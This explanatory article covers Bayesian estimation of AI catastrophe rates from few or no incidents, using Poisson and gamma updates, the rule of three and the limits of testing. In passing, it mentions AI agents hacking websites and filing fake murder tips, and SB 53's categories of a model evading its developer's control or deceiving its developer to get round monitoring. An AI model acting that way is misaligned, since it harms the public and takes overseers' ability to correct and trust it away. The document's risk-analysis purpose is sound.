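# Updating estimates of AI catastrophe rates from few or no incidents

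## What is being estimated, and why the data are thin

People who estimate the risk of a rare accident usually start by dividing the number of accidents so far by the amount of activity in which one could have happened. This is hard to do for AI catastrophes, roughly events in which an AI system contributes to many deaths or enormous damage, because they are very rare and the relevant activity is only a few years old. With so little data, an analyst can use Bayesian statistics. The analyst starts with an estimate based on other evidence, such as expert opinion or the history of other technologies, and updates it by a fixed rule as time passes with or without a catastrophe.

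Suppose someone puts the rate of AI catastrophe at 1% a year, and three years go by without one. Should the estimate fall to 0.9%, to 0.5%, or hardly at all? If one catastrophe happens in those three years instead, the raw count gives a rate of 33% a year. Almost nobody would adopt that figure, but staying at 1% seems stubborn too. The right update in either case depends on how confident the person was in the 1% estimate and what exactly they were counting.

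### Rates and probabilities

The quantity to estimate is the *hazard rate*, λ (lambda), which is the expected number of events per unit of exposure. An *event* is whatever the analyst has decided to count. *Exposure*, T, is the observed amount of opportunity for the event, measured in years, runs, miles or another suitable unit. If λ is 0.01 per year and T is three years, the expected number of events is λT = 0.03.

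A rate differs from a probability, although the two are nearly equal when both are small. If a year is divided into n short slices, each with a chance λ/n of an event, the chance of no event all year is (1 − λ/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λ) as the slices shrink. The probability of at least one event is therefore 1 − exp(−λ) in a year and 1 − exp(−λT) over T years. At λ = 0.01 the yearly probability is 0.995%, so the difference is negligible. At λ = 1, an average of one event a year, it is 63%. Even for small rates, the difference becomes large over long periods: a rate of 0.01 a year gives a probability of 9.5% over ten years, 26% over thirty and 63% over a century, where multiplying the rate by the number of years would give 10%, 30% and 100%.

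The same reasoning yields the chance of any particular number of events, k. This is the Poisson model, the standard one for counts of rare events:

P(k events in exposure T) = (λT)ᵏ × exp(−λT) / k!

(k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, and 0! is 1.) For a rate of 0.01 a year over three years, the formula gives a 97.0% chance of no event, a 2.9% chance of exactly one and a 0.04% chance of two or more, so someone who believes the rate is 1% a year already expects three years without an event.

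The formula holds only under three assumptions, and all of them are shaky for AI.

The events have to be independent, so that one event makes the next neither more nor less likely. But a catastrophe might make another less likely by prompting governments to shut systems down, or more likely by showing other attackers what is possible. Copies of one model also share its flaws, so a thousand companies running the same model for a year do not provide a thousand independent tests of it. Auger (2025), in *Insurers Could Pull Back From AI Coverage*, describes insurers' worry that a single model failure could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once.

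The rate also has to stay constant, which is hard to believe for AI. It would mean that this year's systems are exactly as dangerous as those of three years ago and that people use them about as much. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, lists rapid growth in capability among the features that set AI apart from older safety-critical industries, because it can shift the probabilities suddenly.

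Finally, the analyst has to identify every event. People would notice a disaster with fifty deaths, but they might not notice that an AI system contributed to it. Jackson and colleagues point out that public registers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's contribution, even where other sources confirm it. A rate estimate also needs an exposure time, and *Bayesian inference in probabilistic risk assessment*, a review of engineering methods, warns that in a Poisson model this may be known only as a range.

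The Poisson model is still useful because one can judge how much a failed assumption matters only by comparison with the answer that would follow if the assumption held.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Two people who put the rate of AI catastrophe at 1% and at 0.01% may agree about AI but define catastrophe differently. One may be thinking of a billion-dollar cyberattack and the other of millions of deaths. An estimate therefore needs to state how much harm counts as a catastrophe. California's law on the most advanced AI models, Senate Bill 53, sets such a threshold. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under the text that the online archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53* (2025), a single incident meets the threshold if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people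 or causes more than $1 billion in property losses.

For harm of this size to count, the AI model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The developer's work on the model must also "materially contribute" to the harm. Information does not count if people could have found it in much the same form from a source other than such a model.

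The statute defines a catastrophic *risk*, a foreseeable and material risk of such harm, but has no separate term for a catastrophe. To have something to count, an analyst has to call an event a catastrophe when that harm occurs. Oddly, thirty separate accidents that killed two people each would not count as a catastrophe, despite the sixty deaths, because no single incident reached the threshold. Slow harms, such as mass unemployment, are also excluded. Unlike extinction, a catastrophe in this sense leaves people able to count it.

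An *incident* is a recorded harmful or unauthorised event that falls short of a catastrophe. There are many of these. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* mentions agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) that hacked into websites, and one that submitted fake tips about unsolved murders. The statute's narrower term, "critical safety incident", includes both catastrophes and lesser events. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, but also a loss of control that injures one person. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, even if nobody is injured, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A total of critical safety incidents is therefore not a count of catastrophes, and using it as one in the Poisson formula would be a mistake.

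California's reporting duty may eventually improve the record. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and the office must publish anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027. No such totals exist yet.

### The unit of exposure

A rate is measured per some unit, and changing the unit changes the number. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from aviation. The US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so the limit is one failure in about 114,155 aircraft-years of continuous flight. If 10,000 aircraft were in the air at every moment (an invented figure), the fleet would fly that many aircraft-years in a little over eleven calendar years.

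Forecasts of AI catastrophes depend on whether the rate is measured per year, per model release or per run. Suppose the rate is 0.01 catastrophes a year, and that in one year developers release ten major models and people run them ten billion times. The rate is then one in a thousand per release and one in a trillion per run. If use triples the next year while the number of releases stays the same, an analyst who holds the per-run rate fixed will forecast 0.03 catastrophes, and one who holds the per-release rate fixed will forecast 0.01. Runs are the natural unit if any run could go wrong, but releases are better if the danger lies in a flaw that a new model either has or lacks, because a billion further runs of an old model may then add little risk.

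The NASA note *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate* (Adams, 2017) draws a related distinction between failure on demand, where the analyst counts attempts, and failure while operating, where the analyst measures running time. The binomial model, which gives each attempt a fixed chance of failure, fits the first case, and the Poisson model fits the second. When there are many attempts and each has a tiny chance of failure, the two models agree, for the same reason that slicing the year worked above.

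Measuring exposure in smaller units, such as runs instead of years, makes a record look longer without adding any information. If the catastrophe rate is one in a trillion per run, the expected number of catastrophes in a billion runs is 0.001, the same as in a tenth of a year at a rate of 0.01 per year.

The record is short in most units that bear on catastrophe. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of companies under SB 53 at about five to eight, so three calendar years yield only 15 to 24 developer-years, and those companies build similar systems by similar methods. Murray and colleagues, who tried to check risk models against reality, say the data also contain little real harm that can be linked directly to AI. They make an exception for biological weapons, where the absence of attacks in recent years at least puts an upper bound on the risk. *Open Problems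 in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no relevant history at all for loss of control, where a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. It adds that existing public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports.

Expert judgement can fill some of the gap, but it also depends partly on earlier data. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed estimates when they have no such data to calibrate on.

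### One update, worked through

Bayes' rule combines an earlier estimate with new data. The *prior* is the set of probabilities someone gives to the possible values of λ before seeing the data. The *likelihood* of a value is the chance of the observed data if that value were the true one. To get the *posterior*, the set of probabilities after seeing the data, we multiply each value's prior probability by its likelihood, then divide each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1.

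Suppose the person who said 1% a year was averaging over two possibilities. Either AI is fairly safe and the rate is 0.001 a year, or it is dangerous and the rate is 0.1. They think the safe case is ten times as likely, so it gets a probability of 10/11 and the dangerous case gets 1/11. The average is (10 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.1)/11 = 0.01, the 1% they started with. The likelihoods come from the Poisson formula with T = 3.

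| | Safe: λ = 0.001 | Dangerous: λ = 0.1 | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 90.9% | 9.1% | 1.0% a year |
| Likelihood of no event in 3 years | 0.997 | 0.741 | |
| Posterior after no event | 93.1% | 6.9% | 0.78% a year |
| Likelihood of exactly one event in 3 years | 0.0030 | 0.222 | |
| Posterior after one event | 11.9% | 88.1% | 8.8% a year |

Three years without a catastrophe lower this person's estimate from 1% to 0.78%, while one catastrophe in that time would raise it to 8.8%. The catastrophe changes the estimate more because it is 74 times as likely in the dangerous case as in the safe one, whereas three quiet years are likely in both. After one catastrophe, it would take about 44 more years without another for the estimate to return to 1%.

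A second person also says 1% but is far surer of it, and splits their belief equally between 0.5% and 1.5%. Three quiet years lower this person's estimate to 0.99%, and a catastrophe then raises it only to 1.24%. Both people started with the same estimate and followed the rule correctly. Analysts usually spread the prior over a continuous range of rates rather than just two, most often with a gamma distribution, but the multiplication is the same.

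Uncertainty about λ also changes long-range forecasts. A known rate of 0.01 gives a 26% chance of at least one catastrophe in thirty years. The first person's average rate before any data is also 0.01, but their chance is only 11%, the average of 3.0% in the safe case and 95% in the dangerous one, weighted by 10/11 and 1/11. This is a *predictive probability*, the chance of an event averaged over the remaining uncertainty about the rate. It is less than half of 26% because the first person considers the safe case much more likely.

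### Who wants the number

Developers have to decide whether to release a model. Their safety frameworks, according to Murray and colleagues, set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for how much harm to expect from it. With even a rough estimate of the catastrophe rate, a company could compare the expected harm with a fixed limit, as aviation does, and could later find out if it had been wrong.

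Regulators have begun to ask for risk assessments without saying how to make them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what counts as state of the art.

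Insurers have the most direct need for the rate because they use it to set prices. If a policy paid out $1 billion for each catastrophe, the expected cost would be $10 million a year at the first person's prior, $7.8 million after three quiet years and $88 million after one event. No insurer seems willing to offer cover on that scale. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, Hindustan Times reports, while specialist insurers put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions. Many insurers prefer to exclude the risk. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in US commercial liability filings by mid-2026, and names limited loss history as one reason AI is hard to underwrite.

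## How one event or one event-free year moves a gamma prior

The first person in the worked example above split their belief between two rates, 0.1% and 10% a year. Real uncertainty about AI catastrophe also covers rates between and outside these two. It is usually expressed as a *gamma prior*, a smooth curve over all positive rates. Two numbers, a and b, define the curve, and updating it takes two additions.

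A gamma(a, b) prior gives each rate λ a weight proportional to

λᵃ⁻¹ × exp(−bλ)

This distribution has a mean of *a*/*b* and behaves like a record of *a* events in *b* years. A gamma(10, 1,000) prior carries as much evidence as ten catastrophes in a thousand years, while gamma(0.1, 10) carries only as much as a tenth of a catastrophe in ten years. Both have a mean of 1% a year. The standard deviation is the mean divided by √*a*, so *a*, called the *shape*, sets how wide the curve is relative to its mean.

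With a = 10, there is a 95% probability that the rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% a year. With a = 0.1, there is about a two-thirds chance that it is below 0.1% and a 2.4% chance that it is above 10%. That 2.4% supplies about two-fifths of the average. Someone with this prior thinks AI is probably quite safe but cannot rule out that it is very dangerous. (How to get a and b from surveys or accident histories is a separate problem.)

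### Adding the data

Suppose the analyst now observes k events in exposure T. The Poisson formula gives the chance of this as (λT)ᵏ × exp(−λT) / k!. The factors Tᵏ and k! are the same for every rate, so they cancel when the analyst rescales the posterior to add up to 1. Only the parts containing λ matter:

Prior: λᵃ⁻¹ × exp(−bλ)

Likelihood: λᵏ × exp(−Tλ)

Prior × likelihood: λᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ × exp(−(b + T)λ)

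The last line has the same form as the first, with a + k in place of a and b + T in place of b. The posterior is therefore gamma(a + k, b + T), where k is the number of events and T is the exposure.

The posterior is the same whether the analyst adds three years of data at once or one year at a time. In *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2006) recommend yearly updates to banks, which have to estimate how often fraud, system failures and similar events will cost them money. For each update, a bank needs only last year's posterior and this year's count. Its experts can also adjust the posterior before using it as the next prior, for instance if the bank has introduced a new control.

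Training slides from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, include an example problem about loss of offsite power, in which a nuclear plant loses its supply from the grid. The industry-wide prior is gamma(1.58, 43.96 years), with a mean of 3.6% a year, and the data are one event in 9.2 years. The posterior is gamma(2.58, 53.16 years), with a mean of 4.9% a year. The raw count alone would have given 10.9%. If the 9.2 years had passed with no event, the estimate would have fallen to 3.0%.

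The posterior mean always lies between the prior mean and the observed rate, because it is a weighted average of the two:

(a + k)/(b + T) = [b/(b + T)] × (a/b) + [T/(b + T)] × (k/T)

The weight on the data, T/(b + T), which insurers call the *credibility weight*, depends on how long the observation period T is compared with b. In the nuclear example it is 9.2/53.16, or 17%.

Averaging in this way avoids two absurd estimates that the raw rate gives when data are scarce, one of which is zero. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) studied sudden disconnections from a power system using four years of incident reports, in which some wind farms had never tripped. A raw rate of zero would have removed these farms from the risk calculation, however large they were. The gamma prior gave them a small positive rate, while the estimate for a power link with 53 recorded trips came almost entirely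 from the data.

The raw rate can also be absurdly high after one unlucky event. Shevchenko and Wüthrich imagine a bank that has kept records for only two years and in that time suffered an event whose true rate is one in a hundred years. The raw rate is one event in two years, or 50% a year. They call this a clear overestimate but insist that the bank must still take the event into account. With a gamma(0.5, 50) prior, which has a mean of 1% a year, the bank's estimate would rise to 2.9%.

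### Four people who all say 1%

The table shows the update for four priors with the same mean of 1% a year, so b is 100a years for each shape a.

| Shape a | b (years) | Weight on three years of data | Mean after three event-free years | Mean after one event in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 23% | 0.77% | 8.5% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5.7% | 0.94% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 100 | 2.9% | 0.97% | 1.9% |
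| 10 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.00% | 1.1% |

Three quiet years hardly separate these people, but after one catastrophe their estimates differ by a factor of almost eight.

An event adds 1 to a, which multiplies the mean by (a + 1)/a. That is a factor of 11 for a = 0.1, 3 for a = 0.5, 2 for a = 1 and 1.1 for a = 10. Event-free time t adds to b, which multiplies the mean by b/(b + t). One event-free year lowers the mean by 9% for a = 0.1, 2% for a = 0.5, 1% for a = 1 and 0.1% for a = 10. Halving the mean takes b event-free years, which is ten years for the least certain person (a = 0.1) and a thousand for the most certain (a = 10).

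The likelihood explains this, as it did with two possible rates. An event multiplies the weight of each rate λ by λ, while an event-free year multiplies it by exp(−λ), which is close to 1 unless the rate is very high. *Optimal control under uncertainty* (2018), a mathematical paper on catastrophe bonds, describes the same pattern when the issuer does not know the disaster rate, with beliefs drifting continuously between events and jumping when one occurs.

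Quiet years also leave the shape *a* unchanged. The estimate falls, but its uncertainty relative to its size stays the same because it depends only on *a*. After fifty quiet years, the person with *a* = 0.1 would have an estimate of 0.17% a year, and a catastrophe would still multiply it by 11, to 1.8%. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) uses the same update for hardware failures in space and warns that the posterior stays wide when failures are rare.

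One event in a hundred years matches the 1% annual rate that all four people started with, so after one catastrophe, each person's estimate returns to 1% once total exposure reaches a hundred years, whatever the shape of their gamma prior. If the catastrophe came in the first three years, that means 97 more years without another. The person with two possible rates needed only about 44, because their prior is not a gamma and this shared return date does not hold for priors in general.

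The gamma update counts a catastrophe as one event, but a real one would provide far more information. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, model AI disasters as a *compound Poisson process*, in which one part governs how many events occur and another governs how much damage each does. The gamma update concerns only the number of events. They argue that the harder problem comes earlier, because analysts cannot list everything that could go wrong and tend to infer future risks only from past ones. If the first catastrophe were of a kind nobody had imagined, analysts would add 1 to a, but they would also have reason to rethink what they were counting.

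### Counting runs instead of years

When the record consists of separate attempts, such as test runs of a model, each run either produces the event or does not. The unknown is then the chance p per run, which cannot exceed 1, and the matching prior is the *beta distribution*. A beta(α, β) prior gives each p a weight proportional to pᵅ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹. The chance of k events in n runs is proportional to pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. We multiply the two and add the exponents, as before:

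beta(α, β) with k events in n runs becomes beta(α + k, β + n − k)

The posterior mean is (α + k)/(α + β + n), which is also a weighted average, with weight n/(α + β + n) on the data.

*First time seeing a rare event* by Cook applies this to somebody who has looked at thousands of dogs and then sees one with two tails. It uses a beta(½, ½) prior, a common default. If the first two-tailed dog is number 100,000, there is a 95% probability that the true proportion is between about one and 47 in a million. The raw estimate rises from zero to ten in a million, an infinite relative increase, but the posterior mean only triples, as it does in the gamma model when a = 0.5.

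The beta and gamma versions agree when p is tiny, because (1 − p)ⁿ is then almost exactly exp(−np). If people run a model 1,000 times a year, a gamma(0.5, 50 years) prior on the yearly rate corresponds to a beta(0.5, 50,000) prior on the chance per run. One event in 3,000 runs raises the mean to 1.5/53,000.5, or 0.00283% per run, which is 2.83% a year. The gamma calculation gives the same answer.

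They differ when the beta prior gives much weight to large values of p. The worst case is the uniform prior, beta(1, 1), which treats every chance from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Parameter Estimation* (2015) shows that under this prior, before any data arrive, every possible count from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). An analyst who used it for AI catastrophes would have to consider a thousand catastrophes in a thousand runs as likely as none.

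The uniform prior also makes the answer depend on how the analyst divides time into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, consider a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake and ask for the chance that it goes another ten without one. The uniform prior gives 2/3 if the decade is a single trial and 11/21, or 52%, if each year is a trial. Shorter trials bring the answer down towards a half. The prior changes even though the observations don't, because an average chance of a half per year is a much higher rate than a half per decade.

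More data reduce the disagreement between methods. Sevilla and Erdil also forecast the chance that Chile would have no earthquake of magnitude 8 or above for about seven and a half years. Using the last three such earthquakes, a method based on the gamma distribution gave 38%, while a uniform prior with monthly trials gave 24%. Using fourteen earthquakes since 1906, the gamma method gave 44%, and a uniform prior with yearly trials gave 40%. We shouldn't expect to reduce the disagreement about AI catastrophes in this way, because waiting for fourteen of them would mean accepting enormous harm.

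### The chance of an event next year

For a decision about next year, the useful number is often the chance of at least one catastrophe. If λ were known, the chance of none in the next t years would be exp(−λt). As it is not, the analyst averages exp(−λt) over the gamma distribution. Multiplying the gamma curve by exp(−λt) simply turns b into b + t. The area under the curve λᵃ⁻¹ × exp(−bλ) is proportional to 1/bᵃ, so the average is the ratio of the new area to the old:

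P(no event in the next t years) = (b/(b + t))ᵃ

P(at least one event next year) = 1 − (b/(b + 1))ᵃ

After new data, the same formula applies with a + k in place of a and b + T in place of b. The table gives the results for the four priors.

| Shape a | Next year, before any data | Next year, after three event-free years | Next year, after one event in three years | Next thirty years, before any data |
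|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95% | 0.74% | 7.8% | 12.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.99% | 0.93% | 2.8% | 20.9% |
| 1 | 0.99% | 0.96% | 1.9% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 0.99% | 0.99% | 1.1% | 25.6% |

Over one year, the chance of a catastrophe is close to the mean rate, except for the person with a = 0.1 who has just seen a catastrophe. Their mean rate is 8.5% but their chance is 7.8%, partly because the mean rate includes the possibility of several catastrophes in the same year.

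Over thirty years, uncertainty about the rate lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe, as it did with two possible rates. The least certain person's figure is half the most certain person's. Uncertainty also raises the chance of two or more catastrophes, because the least certain person expects them to cluster in the few worlds where AI is very dangerous. With a = 0.1, that chance is 6.4%, compared with 3.7% for someone who knew the rate to be exactly 1%.

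### Why small falls balance a rare large rise

A person with a gamma prior can be nearly certain that their estimate will be lower next year. Lowering it now would still be a mistake, because today's estimate already equals the average of the estimates they might hold next year, weighted by their probabilities.

To see why, let K be the number of events next year. The average of K is the prior mean, a/b. Next year's estimate will be (a + K)/(b + 1), which averages (a + a/b)/(b + 1). The numerator equals a(b + 1)/b, so b + 1 cancels, leaving a/b.

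With a = 0.1 and b = 10, a year without a catastrophe has a 99.05% chance and lowers the estimate from 1% to 0.91%. Exactly one catastrophe has a 0.90% chance and raises the estimate to 10%, and two or more have about a 0.05% chance and raise it to 19% or higher. Weighted by their probabilities, the three cases contribute 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 percentage points to the average, which is still 1%. Cutting the estimate in advance would count the likely fall but ignore the unlikely rise.

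Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has applied this principle to people, himself included, who become more worried each time a stronger AI model appears. If they expected the model to be that good, their estimate should already have reflected that worry. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied that, once such systems existed, he would put the risk at only about 8%. On reflection he expected to be far more worried than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

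Carlsmith also points out that a person should never give more than a 1/x chance to their probability later rising x-fold, because otherwise their expected future probability would be higher than their current one. Somebody at 1% must therefore be at least 90% sure that they will never reach 10%. The same limit applies to an estimated rate, and the person with a = 0.1 is well within it, with less than a 1% chance of reaching 10% within a year.

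A steady increase in worry during quiet years is harder to fit into the gamma model, where only an event can raise the estimate. Carlsmith allows that it can still be reasonable. His example is a boat on a river that probably, but not certainly, has a waterfall ahead. The passengers expect to worry more as they approach, because they will probably learn that the waterfall is there, and to relax later if it proves small. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is likely to arrive but will probably turn out to be manageable is in a similar position. They are learning from what the systems can do as well as from the count of catastrophes, and they believe the hazard changes over time. A model with a single constant λ includes neither, so people whose estimates rise without an event need to be able to say what other evidence moved them.

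### Fifteen simulated years

We can check whether the gamma update beats simple counting by running a simulation, where the true rate is known. Shevchenko and Wüthrich drew fifteen yearly counts of bank losses from a Poisson distribution with a rate of 0.6 a year: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 1, 2, 0. They then compared two running estimates of the rate. The first was the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the rate that makes the observed counts most probable, which here is the number of events divided by the number of years. The second was the mean of a gamma posterior.

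For the prior, they supposed that an expert expects 0.5 losses a year and is two-thirds sure the true rate is between 0.25 and 0.75. The gamma distribution that fits has a ≈ 3.4 and b ≈ 6.8 years. Updating it with their counts gives these values.

| After year | Losses so far | Maximum likelihood | Gamma posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
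| 12 | 7 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 14 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

For the first four years the raw estimate was zero, which implied that the bank faced no risk. The gamma estimate fell only to 0.32. By year eight the two were fairly close, and by year twelve both were near the true rate. A run of bad years then pushed the raw estimate up to 0.71, while the gamma estimate rose less. Shevchenko and Wüthrich conclude that the Bayesian estimate is less volatile throughout and more accurate when the record is short, and that the data correct an inaccurate prior.

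However, the expert's estimate of 0.5 was close to the true rate of 0.6, so relying on it was bound to help. Had the expert said 0.05 with the same shape parameter, b would have been 68 years, and the estimate after all fifteen years and ten losses would have reached only 0.16, much further from the true rate than the raw count.

Losses that occur about every other year also provide plenty of data for correcting the expert's estimate. But at a true rate of 1% a year, there is an 86% chance of no events in fifteen years. The raw estimate would then stay at zero, and a gamma prior with the same shape and a mean of 1% would update to a mean of 0.96%.

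## What a record of zero events can show

A record with no events is evidence against a high rate, which would probably have produced one by now. Statisticians use such a record to set an upper bound on the rate, and the most common bound can be calculated mentally.

### The rule of three

Suppose an AI system completes n test runs without a failure, and each run has the same unknown chance p of failing. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The usual convention is to stop at the value of p that brings it down to 5%:

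(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* applies it to a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages and can put the chance of a typo on any page below 15%. The exact answer is 13.9%. The approximation improves as n grows, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. They credit the formula to Hanley, who had set it out with Lippman-Hand in a 1983 medical paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

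The Poisson version starts from the chance of no event in exposure T:

exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/T ≈ 3/T

*Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies* (Semkow, 2023) gives the general form, which replaces 5% with any error rate α and makes the bound ln(1/α)/T. For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and the bound is 4.6/T. A hundred event-free years would put the rate below 3% a year with 95% confidence, or below 4.6% with 99% confidence.

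95% confidence means that if the true rate were above 3/T, the chance of seeing no events would be less than 5%. It doesn't mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/T, because assigning a probability to the rate requires a prior.

One prior that makes the two statements agree is the uniform prior on p. After n runs without a failure it becomes beta(1, n + 1), and the probability that p is below 3/n approaches 1 − exp(−3), or 95%, as n grows. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that among the common priors meant to express ignorance, only this one and a less familiar one named after Zellner conform with the rule. For a yearly rate, the matching prior is flat over all values of λ. It is the gamma prior with a = 1 and b = 0, which acts like one earlier event in no exposure at all. (The Jeffreys prior, which acts like half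 an event, gives 1.9/T.)

Someone with real prior information will get a different bound from the rule of three, which gives one catastrophe a year after three event-free years. After the same three years, the person in the earlier tables with a = 1 and b = 100 years would have a 95% bound of 3/(100 + 3), or 2.9% a year.

### Two misreadings

The 3/n bound is deliberately pessimistic, so using it as an estimate of the risk distorts comparisons. Suppose one AI model fails in none of 100 runs and another fails in two of 100. If an analyst uses 3/n for the first and the raw rate for the second, their estimated risks are 3% and 2%, and the model with the better record looks worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects to the rule partly because analysts may mix methods in this way.

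The same paper points out that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several risks. If a system can fail in ten separate ways and none occurred in 1,000 runs, the bound on each is 0.3%, and adding them gives 3%. Yet the system had no failures of any kind in those runs, so the bound on all ten together is also 0.3%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative", which means using all the available information in the prior and basing the decision on the whole posterior.

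The other misreading is that if there were no events in n trials, there will be at most three in the next n. Tuyl and colleagues explain that the 3 is a limit on the *expected* number of events. If the rate were at the bound, the next n trials would produce three events on average, with a 35% chance of more than three.

With a flat prior, the chance of exactly k events in a second period of the same length is (1/2)ᵏ⁺¹, which gives 1/2 for no events, 1/4 for one, 1/8 for two and 1/16 for three. The chance of at most two is therefore 87.5%, and the chance of at most three is 93.75%. Tuyl and colleagues place the true confidence of the misread rule between these two figures. To reach 95%, the limit must be four events, and they suggest a "Rule of Four" for this purpose.

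### How much exposure a low bound needs

Turning the rule round gives the event-free exposure needed for any given bound.

| Upper bound on the rate | Event-free years needed, 95% confidence | Event-free years needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 30 | 46 |
| 1% a year | 300 | 460 |
| 0.1% a year | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.01% a year | 30,000 | 46,000 |

Three calendar years without an AI catastrophe are not nearly enough, because they only put an upper bound of one a year on the rate. Counting developers separately does not help, because the 24 developer-years mentioned earlier give an upper bound of 12.5% per developer-year, which is still one a year across eight developers.

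The record is also likely to stay event-free for long enough only if the true rate is well below the bound. At a true rate of 0.5% a year, the chance of getting through 300 years without an event is 22%, and at 0.1% it is 74%. A single event raises the 95% bound to 4.7/T, so the analyst would then need a record of about 474 years to bring the bound back down to 1%. The method doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to record the event.

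Test runs are much easier to accumulate than years of observation. *CORE-RL* (2026), which studies how to certify AI control policies, calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to put the failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a figure of 299 prompts without a failure for a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Red-teaming means trying to provoke harmful behaviour.

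Kaur also asks how well a record without failures distinguishes a feared rate from one half as high. If none of a benchmark's 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, that result is 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. When harms are rare, the result therefore provides almost no evidence about which rate is right, because it was likely at both.

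For common harms, a record of zero events can be stronger evidence than a record with one. At a feared rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers, so seeing none would be surprising. By Kaur's calculation, finding no harmful answers is more informative than finding one if the feared rate is above about 0.13%, and less informative if it is below. The feared rates of AI catastrophes are far below that threshold.

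### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Aviation engineers faced this problem before AI evaluations existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that flight software meets a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The limit is not excessive. They note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over thirty years.

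They began with the gamma prior and the predictive formula from the previous section. To represent an observer with no prior opinion, they considered letting a and b both shrink towards zero, so that the data would decide everything. With no failures this breaks down. The posterior is proportional to 1/λ, which has an infinite area under its curve and so gives no usable probabilities. They turned instead to the flat prior, which gives

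P(no event for another t) = T/(T + t)

When t equals T, this probability is 1/2, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another thousand. Testers would have to watch a system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before it had even odds of running for another billion.

They admit that a flat prior is unrealistic, so they also worked out what an observer must believe before a 1,000-hour test for a pass to imply at least even odds that the system will last a million hours. One prior that just reaches this target has a = 0.11 and b = 837 hours, but an observer with that prior already gave the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test. Larger values of a make the test matter even less. With a = 0.5, the observer must start at 49.9%.

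An analyst who sees three years without an AI catastrophe and concludes that the rate is extremely low is in much the same position. Nearly all of the analyst's confidence must have come from something other than the three-year record.

Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testing would take to produce one failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the average wait is 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

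Running many copies at once works for some risks, and driverless-car companies build up mileage this way. It cannot work for estimating how many events per calendar year affect the whole world, because there is only one world to observe.

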